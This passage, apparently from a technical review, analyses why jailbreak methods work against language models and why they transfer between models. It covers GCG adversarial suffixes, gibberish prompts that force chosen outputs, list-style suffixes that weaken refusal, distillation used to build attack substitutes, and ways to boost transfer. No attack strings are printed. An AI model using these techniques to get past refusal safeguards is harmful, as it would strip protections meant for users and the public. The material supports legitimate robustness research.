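The two smaller models scored at least 92% as high after training with no instructions as they did after training with readable ones. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B did best after training with empty instructions (0.579) and worst with readable ones (0.545). MixEval mostly tests knowledge that a model had before this training, so a high score is weak evidence that the model learned from the instructions.

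The results for Llama-3-70B are more informative. Training on readable instructions raised its score by 0.129 over training on empty ones, and training on unnatural instructions raised it by 0.117. The model evidently learned something from the unnatural text that it did not learn from random tokens, probably how an answer should depend on the request. But Duan and colleagues did not train a model on shuffled instructions, which would have shown whether the remaining keywords were enough. The keywords may have been enough, since shuffled text kept more than half of the accuracy in the test with invented facts.

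In another test, Duan and colleagues trained four models on unnatural versions of arithmetic problems and tested them on new problems in the same form. Average accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on readable problems and 14.5% on empty ones. The strings therefore have regularities that a model can learn. But the training may only have taught the models to pick words out of a certain kind of noise, which the test problems also contained. Ilyas and colleagues had tested their classifiers on ordinary pictures, which is a harder test of whether the patterns are useful outside the altered data.

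### Gibberish that produces a chosen sentence

A string can control a model's output without corresponding to any readable text. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to find 20-token prompts that made chat models write a chosen sentence exactly. On Vicuna-7B, they found such prompts for 66% of Wikipedia sentences, 40% of news headlines, 35% of sentences from company emails and 81% of harmful sentences. The corresponding rates for Llama-2-7B were 40%, 29%, 20% and 55%.

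On average, a prompt shared only about two tokens with its target sentence, and prompts that shared more were not significantly more successful. Some tokens instead indicated where such a sentence might appear. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although none of the target sentences did. A model trained on web pages would have learned what sort of text follows those words, so they are close to the statistical cues in the image theory, except that people can recognize them too.

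People can make sense of much of this gibberish afterwards. Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found unintelligible prompts that produce much the same behavior as ordinary ones, even in other models. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analyzed 208 such prompts for Pythia-6.9B, each ten tokens long. They could shorten 73% of them without changing the output. The last token could almost never be removed, and it usually led naturally into the first word of the output. Some of the other tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, and others were keywords loosely related to the output.

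The researchers also read prompts alongside their outputs and marked the tokens that looked important. Those tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so the researchers' judgements were better than chance. Looking like nonsense is therefore poor evidence of a hidden pattern, although the remaining tokens could still contain such patterns.

Many of the prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of those that Cherepanova and Zou found, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. The image attacks that Crawford and colleagues classed as bugs were fragile too, but the comparison is loose. Deleting a token is a larger change than cropping a picture, and a prompt counted as broken if even one word of the target sentence was wrong.

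The search succeeded less than 3% of the time when the target was a random string of tokens. This fits the idea that the prompts mostly guide a model towards text it was already fairly likely to produce, though a stronger search might succeed more often.

Cherepanova and Zou suggest a simpler explanation for why harmful sentences were no harder to produce than harmless ones. Refusal training uses readable requests, so it may have little effect on unreadable strings. If so, a string could get past refusal just because it is unlike the training examples, even if it contains no information about refusal. Their data do not settle this, because the harmful sentences were also among the most predictable, and collections of more predictable sentences were generally easier to produce.

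### Suffixes derived from harmless answers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, tested more directly whether an ordinary feature can weaken refusal. For each of two styles, verse and a structured list of points, they collected harmless requests with answers in that style and searched for a single suffix that would produce the style whatever the request. They then appended the suffix to harmful requests that had not been used in the search.

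On Mistral-7B, which had weak safety training, the verse suffix succeeded on 66.8% of harmful requests and the list suffix on 88.3%. On Llama-2-7B, the verse suffix never succeeded, but the list suffix succeeded on 67.8%. Both suffixes imposed their style on about 87% of harmless requests to Llama-2, so the strength of their effect on style doesn't explain the difference. Lists may be more closely associated with compliance. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because so many harmful requests involve step-by-step instructions.

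In fine-tuning, too, the style of the training data mattered more than the additional training itself. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 72.7% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless answers in list form, compared with 4.9% after fine-tuning on verse and 0.5% after fine-tuning on a random selection of harmless answers.

These results support the claim that a feature learned from harmless text can override a refusal, but not the further claim that the feature must be invisible to people, since anyone can recognize a list. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the features they studied are robust in the sense that people can recognize them. Some of the suffixes they derived from harmful answers also gave harmless answers a recognizable style, but others had no style the researchers could identify.

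### Weak cues that add up

Readable text may offer a closer match to non-robust features than gibberish does. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, put irrelevant material before a question with two possible answers. It might be a list of animals before a question about whether the model prefers 5 or 7, or a short story before a moral question. They varied the animals or the wording of the story in 12,000 random combinations and recorded the log-odds of one answer, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the other. They then fitted the formula

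log-odds = β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L)

where s_i is the animal or wording in position i and β_i(s_i) is its separate effect. Across models and questions, this simple sum typically explained about three-quarters of the variation. Weak effects in the same direction can therefore produce a strong one. For example, ten cues that each add 0.5 to the log-odds would together raise a probability of 50% to 99.3%. In one case, replacing six sentences of a story with paraphrases changed Qwen3-8B's answer from "no" with 94% probability to "yes" with 99.93%.

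This resembles the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that many small changes to an image add up, but with word choices in place of pixel values. Each paraphrase keeps the meaning of its sentence, which limits the attack much as image research limits how far an image can be changed. Many cues also push other models in the same direction, as we would expect from the theory of non-robust features.

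Even so, the cues may not count as non-robust features, because the question of whether a model prefers 5 or 7 has no correct label for them to predict. A paraphrase could shift the answer because of a correlation in the training text or an accident in how the model combines words, and measuring the shift does not show which of these caused it.

### An exact counterpart for refusal

The analogy between unreadable strings and non-robust features is only partial. Duan and colleagues required their strings to translate back into the original sentence, so the strings must carry recoverable meaning, whereas a non-robust feature only has to make one label more likely. More importantly, the classifier's success in the relabelling experiment was surprising because the visible content of a picture conflicted with its label. The words left in an unnatural instruction agree with the answer that follows,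 so a model can learn from them without using any hidden pattern.

An exact counterpart would use the decision to refuse or comply as the label. Experimenters would start with a chat model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. They would alter each harmful request until the model complied and each harmless one until it refused, then train a new model to predict these reversed decisions from the altered requests and test it on unaltered ones. The new model should be a base model with no refusal training, and it should learn only a one-word decision, because full answers could teach it about the requests in other ways.

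Everything a person can see in this training set would teach the model to comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. If the new model still refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones, the alterations would have to contain patterns that also separate the two kinds of request in ordinary text. That would be strong evidence for non-robust features of refusal. If it learned the reversed rule instead, the alterations could still work as attacks, but they would look more like the bugs that Nakkiran constructed.

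The form of the alteration would matter a lot. An adversarial change to an image alters pixels, which every ordinary image also has. A suffix of odd tokens may resemble nothing in an ordinary request, so a model could learn to follow the suffix without learning anything it could use on requests that lack it. Small changes of wording, like those in *Model Hypnosis*, would make a fairer test because ordinary requests vary in the same ways.

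Such an experiment would also need controls for the objections raised about images. One copy of the new model should train on unaltered requests that the original model misclassified, as in Wallace's experiment, to show whether the alterations are needed. The alterations should contain no words that a reader would connect with harm or refusal, to rule out the leakage that Goh measured. Neither Duan and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues ran a test of this kind, so their results don't show whether refusal depends on patterns that people cannot see.

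## Why some adversarial suffixes work on other models

The theory of non-robust features predicts that adversarial suffixes transfer between models, and early results on chatbots seemed to fit this prediction. Later results are less consistent, so it helps to establish how often suffixes transfer before asking why.

Zou and colleagues used GCG to search for suffixes that worked on 25 harmful requests and several open models at once. They made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, and a third using those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then added the suffixes to 388 other harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to commercial models whose weights they could not see.

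| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Success with any suffix, including all three joined together | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

These models date from 2023 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. But the results made transfer look like a general property of GCG suffixes, with Claude 2 as an exception. Zou and colleagues cautioned that Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and that attacks on image classifiers transfer especially well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. This could explain the high success rate on GPT-3.5, but not the 66% rate on Google's PaLM 2, although PaLM 2 had eight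 chances per request to give a harmful answer.

Transfer also depended on when the search stopped. In the run on four models, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though the suffix kept improving slightly on its source models. The search may first have found weaknesses that many models share and then ones specific to Vicuna and Guanaco.

### Transfer in a wider set of models

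Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They made three suffixes for each group of source models that Zou and colleagues had used. They measured success with a classifier that detects harmful answers, instead of the older test that looked for refusal phrases, and subtracted the success rate of the same requests without a suffix.

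Some suffixes worked on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but the average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Those three are among six models whose developers used preference optimization, which adjusts a model towards answers that raters prefer. Suffixes rarely transferred to these six. The developers of the other seven models had only fine-tuned them on example answers, but suffixes also failed on one of those, OpenChat-3.5-7B.

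A model that reliably refuses harmful requests can still be easy to attack. In a further test, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The fine-tuned model refused harmful requests about as reliably as the chat model, giving harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of them across five collections. Yet GCG broke it within a few steps, while the chat model was much harder to break. The two models share a base, so the difference must come from the later training, perhaps because of preference optimization itself or simply more extensive safety training.

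Suffixes made on preference-trained models did not transfer reliably either. Those made on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa, although the two models come from the same developer and should have much in common. These failures are only weak evidence against explanations based on shared patterns, because the suffixes often failed on their source models too. Three suffixes made on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues do not claim that transferable suffixes for such models don't exist.

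Subtracting the success rate without a suffix can change whether a suffix appears to transfer. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) tested GCG suffixes on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The median success rate was 55% on the model a suffix was made for and 8.75% on the others. Without any suffix, the same models gave harmful answers to between 13.8% and 52.8% of the requests. The typical transferred suffix therefore made a model less likely to comply, although the raw 8.75% would look like some transfer. The odd tokens may have disrupted the model's processing of the request.

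### Moving a request away from refusal

Some suffixes do transfer, though, both to other models and to other requests on the same model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for what distinguishes them. They used a measure from earlier work by Andy Arditi and colleagues, the refusal direction. It is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests, taken at the last token of the prompt and at a chosen layer:

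v = mean(a_harmful) − mean(a_harmless)

This vector causally affects refusal. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

Let a be the activation for a harmful request and a′ the activation for the same request with a suffix. The dot product a·v measures how strongly the request alone points towards refusal. Ball and colleagues then split the effect of the suffix into two parts:

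suffix push = a·v − a′·v

orthogonal shift = ‖(a′ − p(a′)) − (a − p(a))‖, where p(x) = (x·v / ‖v‖²) v

The push is how far a suffix moves the activation against the refusal direction. The function p gives the part of an activation that lies along that direction, and the orthogonal shift is the length of the rest of the movement. In two dimensions, with v = (1, 0), a suffix that moves the activation from (5, 1) to (2, 5) has a push of 3 and an orthogonal shift of 4.

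Ball and colleagues ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. They tested each suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. An automated judge labeled the answers, and a person who checked 2,000 of them agreed with 98.65% of the labels.

They then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how the log-odds of success change when a measure rises by one standard deviation. The regression also accounted for some requests being easier than others and some suffixes being stronger. The table shows the effects of push and orthogonal shift when each was the only measure in the regression, and then the share of the variation in success that different measures explained.

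| Model | Effect of push | Effect of orthogonal shift | Explained by similarity of requests | Explained by push, shift and initial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 2.59 | 1.44 | 4.8% | 68.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.87 | 0.08 | 0.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.56 | 2.54 | 3.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.28 | 1.06 | 0.8% | 19.4% |

Push predicts success on every model. In the regression with all the measures, a typical suffix had about a 0.06% chance of working on a typical request to Llama-2, compared with about 2% for a suffix with a push one standard deviation above average. With push controlled for, a larger orthogonal shift was associated with more success on Qwen and Llama-3.2 but less on Vicuna and Llama-2. On three of the four models, suffixes were less likely to work on requests that pointed more strongly towards refusal. There was no significant effect on Llama-3.2.

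On every model, the similarity between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in how well a suffix made for one worked on the other, even when similarity was measured with the model's own activations. A shared refusal direction would account for this. If very different harmful requests all lead to refusal through the same direction, a suffix that pushes against it can work on any of them.

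This is good evidence about how suffixes work, but weaker evidence about why they transfer. Ball and colleagues measured the push on the same request, suffix and model whose answer they were trying to predict. A suffix that makes a model comply will usually have reduced the internal signal for refusal first, so a strong relationship between the two is not surprising. That relationship doesn't explain why a suffix found on one request reduces the signal on another.

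### Transfer in two directions

Ball and colleagues also transferred suffixes between Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Suffixes from Llama worked on Qwen much more often than the reverse. From Llama to Qwen, push and initial refusal had effects similar to those within Qwen, though push mattered less. From Qwen to Llama, none of the three measures had a significant effect. But so few of those suffixes succeeded that the regression had little variation to fit, so this result is not evidence of a different mechanism.

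Similarity between models doesn't easily explain this asymmetry on its own, because it is the same in both directions. The simplest addition is to assume that models also differ in how large a push they can withstand. Llama-3.2 was the hardest of the four models to attack with suffixes made on the target model itself. A suffix strong enough to break Llama may therefore be more than strong enough for Qwen, while one that barely works on Qwen may fail on Llama.

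### Using the measures to build better attacks

If push causes transfer, increasing it should produce suffixes that transfer more often. Ball and colleagues added a reward for push to GCG's objective and ran the search on Llama-3.2 for 20 requests. At the best of the six reward strengths they tried, the success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14%, or from 552 to 855 successes in 40,000 attempts. A reward for orthogonal shift, tested on far fewer suffixes, raised the success rate from 1.45% to 2.65%, or from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000 attempts.

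These gains are large in relative terms, but almost all attempts still failed. The comparison probably overstates the method's benefit slightly, because the researchers chose the best reward strength using the same results they report. One attempt in twenty tested a suffix on the request it was made for, so some of the gain may not be transfer. The strongest rewards for either measure made the attack worse than ordinary GCG, perhaps because the search then put too little weight on getting the model to agree to the request.

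In a second test, the researchers changed the requests instead, using Vicuna to write ten paraphrases of each one. Paraphrases that pointed less towards refusal were easier to attack, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2, which accounts for about 1% and 3% of the variation. Both tests found an effect in the same direction as the regression, but neither came close to making transfer reliable.

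### Models that represent harmless text alike

Each model has its own refusal direction, in its own coordinates, so a push along that direction can't by itself explain why the same string works on two models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) looks for the explanation in how models represent text in general, including text unrelated to refusal.

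One study compared 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. To measure similarity, it gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded an activation for each prompt from a layer about 80% of the way through the model. For each model, it then listed every prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, meaning the other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is the number of pairs of prompt and neighbour that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two models share 40 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity is 40/160, or 0.25. The measure can compare models whose activations have different coordinates or different numbers of dimensions.

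The attacks applied 33 ways of disguising a request to each of 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 inputs. Most of the 33 used role-play, encodings or persuasion, and only a few were suffixes like those from GCG. Each model answered every input ten times, and an automated judge scored the answers. An input's strength on the source model was its average score, and its success on the target model was determined by the highest of its ten scores.

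Angell and colleagues then tested how well an input's strength on a source model predicted its success on a target model. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that failed. This probability was always high for pairs of models with very similar representations. It varied widely for less similar pairs and was high for some of them. It followed similarity more closely among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Similar representations therefore seem to be sufficient but not necessary for two models to share weaknesses.

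This measure concerns which inputs work better than others, not how many work, so two models can rank all 10,329 inputs in the same order even if nearly all of them fail on one model. Angell and colleagues also averaged the results for the two directions of transfer between each pair of models. Their findings are therefore compatible with the one-sided transfer between Llama-3.2 and Qwen, but cannot explain it.

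### Making one model resemble another

Models in the same family share representations, but they also share training data, design and developers, so the correlation does not show that similar representations cause transfer. To test whether they do, Angell and colleagues made models more similar by distillation, which here meant training a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's safety training, they mixed in 5,120 of its own refusals. The training data therefore included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

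The distillation experiment used three pairs of models from different families. When Qwen-2.5-14B learned from Gemma-2-27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three pairs, inputs that were strong on the student succeeded more often on the teacher after distillation. GCG suffixes made on the distilled student also transferred better than those made on the original student.

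Zou and colleagues had proposed nearly the same experiment to test whether Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers explained their results. The outcome supports their suspicion that it did. It also shows that an attacker can build a useful substitute for a model without seeing that model's refusals. Developers could not prevent this even by withholding every harmful answer.

Distillation is a less clean test of similarity itself. A student also picks up the teacher's style, such as its usual opening words and frequent use of lists, and either could help an attack transfer. Training also changes which inputs count as strong on the student, so the before-and-after comparison uses different sets of inputs. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that transfer did not rise in step with similarity, and suggest this may be because they measured similarity at only one layer. A useful control would be a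 student trained on answers from an unrelated teacher. If its suffixes transferred to the original teacher just as well, the gain would have little to do with that teacher's representations.

### Interference between concepts

A third explanation starts from how networks store information. In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be mutually perpendicular. A network that represents concepts as directions, and has more concepts than dimensions, must therefore let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. Interpretability researchers usually call these concepts features, but they need not be the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

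The cost of superposition is interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write an activation as a sum of concept directions vᵢ of length 1, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ with which the concept is present. Reading off concept j then gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all other concepts i

On ordinary inputs, few concepts are present at once, so the second term stays small. An attacker can choose an unusual combination in which the small contributions to that term all have the same sign. Fifty unrelated concepts, each present at a strength of 0.1 and overlapping with the target by 0.1, together add 0.5 to the reading. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many small changes to pixels add up, and the same argument applies here to concepts inside the network.

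Superposition also suggests why attacks transfer. Stevinson and colleagues studied a small linear network that squeezes its input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If E is the matrix that maps inputs to this layer and w_j and w_k are the directions for two classes, the most effective small change for turning class j into class k is proportional to

Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Rotating all the directions together leaves this formula unchanged. Two networks can therefore use entirely different coordinates and still be vulnerable to the same change, as long as their concepts overlap in the same pattern. In the experiments, attacks found by gradient search closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Transfer between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data forced them into similar patterns of overlap.

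*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes another of these experiments, in which the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. The directions settled at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This shows that superposition can cause vulnerability in such a network. Stevinson and colleagues do not claim it is the only cause.

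In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that stored up to 100 concepts in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced both. They also reinterpret the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. In their account, the altered pictures taught a new classifier something useful because the alterations activated combinations of real concepts, not because they contained separate patterns that people cannot see.

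Gorton and Lewis have less direct evidence from a full-sized network, because nobody knows the true concepts in such a network. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. The activations of ResNet18, an image classifier, were easier to rewrite this way after training against attacks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. But Shi and colleagues cite work using a different measure, which found that the estimated number of concepts could increase as networks became more robust. They conclude that the role of superposition in ordinary deep networks is unresolved.

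All this evidence comes from toy networks and image classifiers. If the same idea applies to suffixes, a string of odd tokens weakly activates many unrelated concepts, whose overlaps with the refusal direction add up and shift the model away from refusing. That would explain why suffixes look like random text and why one suffix can work on requests about different subjects. It would also explain why suffixes transfer unevenly, since separately trained models may arrange their concepts differently.

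### Which features suffixes activate

Saiyed and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to list the features that each suffix activated most strongly in a language model. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of features in both divided by the number in either. Suffixes made on different models had an average overlap of 0.36 with one another but only 0.09 with random text. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that attacks converge on a shared set of features, which would explain transfer.

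However, the random texts had an average overlap of 0.33 with each other, almost as high as the suffixes did. The overlap of 0.09 between suffixes and random text therefore shows that the two activate different features, but not that suffixes are unusually alike. Of the three models, only Llama-8B gives some support for that. On this model, GCG suffixes had an overlap of 0.37 and random texts 0.28, and the gap was wider for BEAST, a search that doesn't use gradients. On Gemma-9B and Mistral-7B, suffixes were no more alike than random texts were.

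Saiyed and colleagues also inserted the autoencoders into the models, so that every activation at one layer had to pass through the sparse set of features. When both models had an autoencoder, the median success rate of GCG suffixes transferred between them fell from 8.75% to 2.65%. On Gemma-2-9B, suffixes made on the unmodified model succeeded 0.9% of the time when the autoencoder used about 11 features per activation and 21.2% when it used about 310. The suffixes might depend on many weak activations that a sparse summary leaves out, as superposition would predict. But in the main experiment on the same model, inserting an autoencoder also reduced the rate of harmful answers to requests without a suffix from 29.6% to 1.8%, so it evidently affected much more than the model's response to suffixes.

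### Telling the explanations apart

Shared non-robust features, similar representations and superposition are partly compatible explanations. The explanations based on non-robust features and superposition describe what an attack exploits, while the one based on similar representations describes how much two models have in common. Non-robust features and superposition would both give similar models similar weaknesses, so the results of Angell and colleagues fit all three explanations.

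Their similarity score cannot separate the explanations either. Suppose a model's activation is Wf, where f lists the strengths of the concepts in a prompt and the columns of W are the concepts' directions. The squared distance between the activations for two prompts is then (f − f′)ᵀWᵀW(f − f′). The matrix WᵀW contains the overlaps between the concepts' directions, so a score based on nearest neighbours depends on these overlaps as well as on which concepts the model has. Shi and colleagues describe the same problem with other similarity measures, under which two networks with identical concepts can score as less similar than two that share only some of their concepts.

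A more informative measurement would divide a suffix's push into the contributions of individual concepts:

suffix push ≈ −Σ Δaᵢ(vᵢ·v)

Here Δaᵢ is the change that the suffix causes in the strength of concept i, and v is the refusal direction. If suffixes work through non-robust features, most of the shift along v should come from patterns associated with compliance in ordinary text, like the request for a list that Zhao and colleagues studied. If they work through superposition, most of it should come from many small contributions by concepts without that association.

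To find out why a suffix transfers, researchers could make suffixes on one source model and try them on several target models. The targets would all have the same similarity score with the source and be equally hard to attack directly. Some targets would associate different ordinary patterns with compliance than the source does, which researchers could arrange by changing the examples used in refusal training. Others would differ from the source in how concepts overlap, for instance because they started from different random weights.

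If transfer fell only for the first group, shared non-robust features would be the better explanation. If it fell only for the second, that would favour superposition. If it didn't change for either group, that would favour overall similarity as the explanation, whatever the suffix exploits.

The main obstacle to both experiments is that they require knowing a model's concepts and their directions, which sparse autoencoders can only estimate. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. The first experiments would therefore be more reliable in a small language model trained on artificial text, where the researchers had chosen the concepts.

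## How far inserted tokens can move a transformer

Ball and colleagues measured how far a suffix moves the activation at the end of a prompt. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which only self-attention carries information from one token position to another. A useful limit on how strongly self-attention responds to changed or added tokens would therefore also limit what a suffix can do. Mathematicians have proved several limits on this response since 2019, and interpretability researchers later measured how suffixes affect attention in real chat models.

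### How self-attention combines tokens

A self-attention layer receives one vector xᵢ for each position and uses three matrices, Q, K and V, which it learned in training. For position i, it gives every position j a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average:

sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ)/√m

Pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ Vxⱼ

Here m is the length of the list of numbers Qxᵢ. The step from scores to weights is the softmax.

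Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and the last token's attention scores for them are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the vectors Vxⱼ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is about (0.76, 0.33). An inserted fourth token with a score of 4 and the vector (−1, 0) has an exponential of 54.6. It gets 83% of the weight and leaves 17% for the original three tokens, which have not changed. The output becomes about (−0.70, 0.06).

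A real model runs many such "heads" in parallel in each layer, adds their outputs to the vector already at that position, and alternates attention with other operations. Models that generate text use masking, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. An appended suffix therefore can't change any activation of the request before it and can act only through later positions. In a chatbot, these are the suffix's own tokens, a few fixed template tokens that end the user's turn and open the model's, and the answer.

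### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

A Lipschitz constant for the whole model would guarantee that small enough shifts of the embeddings can't turn a refusal into compliance. Finding one this way requires a constant for each layer. Luo and colleagues show that the softmax has a constant of 1/2, correcting earlier papers that gave it as 1. But the scores that go into the softmax are products of two token vectors, so a small change to one vector can have a large effect if the other vectors are long.

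Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, used this to prove that no constant holds for all inputs. In the simplest version of their proof, each token is a single number. A token with the value 0 gives every token the same score, so its output is the plain average. If the token moves slightly away from 0, it starts to favour tokens on one side, and its output changes at a rate of

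a·Var(x) + 1/N

where a is a learned number, Var(x) is the variance of the N tokens, and V is 1. With a = 1 and tokens at −10, 0 and 10, the rate is 67. With tokens at −100, 0 and 100, it is 6,667. The tokens can lie as far apart as one likes, so the rate has no upper limit.

Dot-product attention has a Lipschitz constant if the size of its inputs is limited. Kim and colleagues instead redesigned attention to compute scores from the distance between vectors, and proved that this version has a Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of tokens. Language models have mostly kept the dot product, but they normalize each vector before attention, which limits its length.

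### Growth with the length of the prompt

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out the constant for inputs of limited size. If no vector is longer than R, and A stands for KᵀQ/√m, the Lipschitz constant of masked attention over n tokens is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

where ‖·‖ is the most a matrix can stretch a vector. The bound grows as √n, so a prompt four times as long has a bound about twice as high. For unmasked attention, the bound grows at the same rate, and Castin and colleagues proved that some inputs reach that rate as long as n is below a limit that is exponential in R². They report that real prompts are always shorter than this limit.

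They then measured the slope of individual attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. For BERT and for a GPT-2 with random weights, the slope grew roughly as n^(1/4), so a passage had to be sixteen times as long for the slope to double. To make it grow as √n, they had to construct inputs in which all the vectors but one were identical. In the trained GPT-2, the slope could grow even faster than √n, apparently because the size of the normalized vectors correlated with passage length.

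The reason for the growth suggests that longer prompts need not make a model easier to attack. Suppose every position puts all its weight on the same token, V leaves vectors unchanged, and that token moves by a distance ε. Each of the n outputs then moves by ε, so the combined distance is √n·ε even though no single output has moved further than the token did. A model's decision to refuse depends mainly on the last few positions before the answer, so a figure that combines the movement at every position can rise without the decision becoming less stable. The constructed inputs are also sequences of vectors, and Castin and colleagues did not look for text that would produce them.

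### A bound that depends on where attention goes

The bound from Castin and colleagues takes no account of how a layer distributes its attention on a given input. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived one that does. With X as the matrix of all the token vectors and P as the matrix of attention weights, the slope at X is at most

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖M(Pᵢ)‖)

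M(Pᵢ) describes how fast the attention weights of position i respond to its scores. Its size is largest, at 1/2, when the position splits its attention equally between two tokens. It is small when attention is concentrated on one token (0.095 for a split of 95% to 5%) or spread evenly over many (0.01 for 100 tokens). The bound takes the largest value over all positions, so one position that splits its attention almost equally between two tokens is enough to raise it.

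In theory the new bound can grow faster than √n with length, but it was tighter on the image models that Yudin and colleagues tested. They also found that penalizing M during training made image classifiers more resistant to attack, but they did not test this on a language model.

A large change can have a large effect even where the slope is low. For example, a position might attend to only two tokens, one from the request and one from the suffix. The suffix token gets 0.7% of the attention if its score is 5 below the other token's, and 99.3% if its score is 5 above. M has a size of only 0.013 in both cases, so a small change to the scores would have hardly any effect, but going from the first case to the second moves nearly all of the attention to the suffix token. The slope is steeper between the two, and an attacker can cross that range with a single token swap.

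### Why the bounds do not cover an attack

Slopes measured at real text describe the effect of very small changes, but swapping a token makes a large one. The general bound from Castin and colleagues does cover swaps, because it holds for any two inputs of the same length whose vectors stay within R, but it is too loose to be useful. In trained models, they found that a quantity no larger than ‖A‖R² was in the hundreds or more. Even with ‖A‖R² = 100 and 100 tokens, the bound allows the combined output to move 1,741·‖V‖ times as far as the input. Every output is an average of vectors no longer than ‖V‖R, so the combined output can't move further than 20·‖V‖R anyway. The bound therefore adds information only for changes shorter than about R/87, or about 1% of the maximum vector length.

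A Lipschitz constant compares the distance between two outputs with the distance between two inputs. Inserting tokens changes the length of the input, and there is no ordinary distance between a list of 100 vectors and a list of 120.

### A prompt as a distribution over tokens

Mathematicians can compare prompts of different lengths by treating each prompt as a distribution, in which each of its n tokens carries a weight of 1/n at its own point in the embedding space. This mean-field view suits unmasked attention, which ignores the order of its inputs apart from any position information already in the vectors. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two such distributions are. In the version used here, it is the square root of the average squared distance that weight has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

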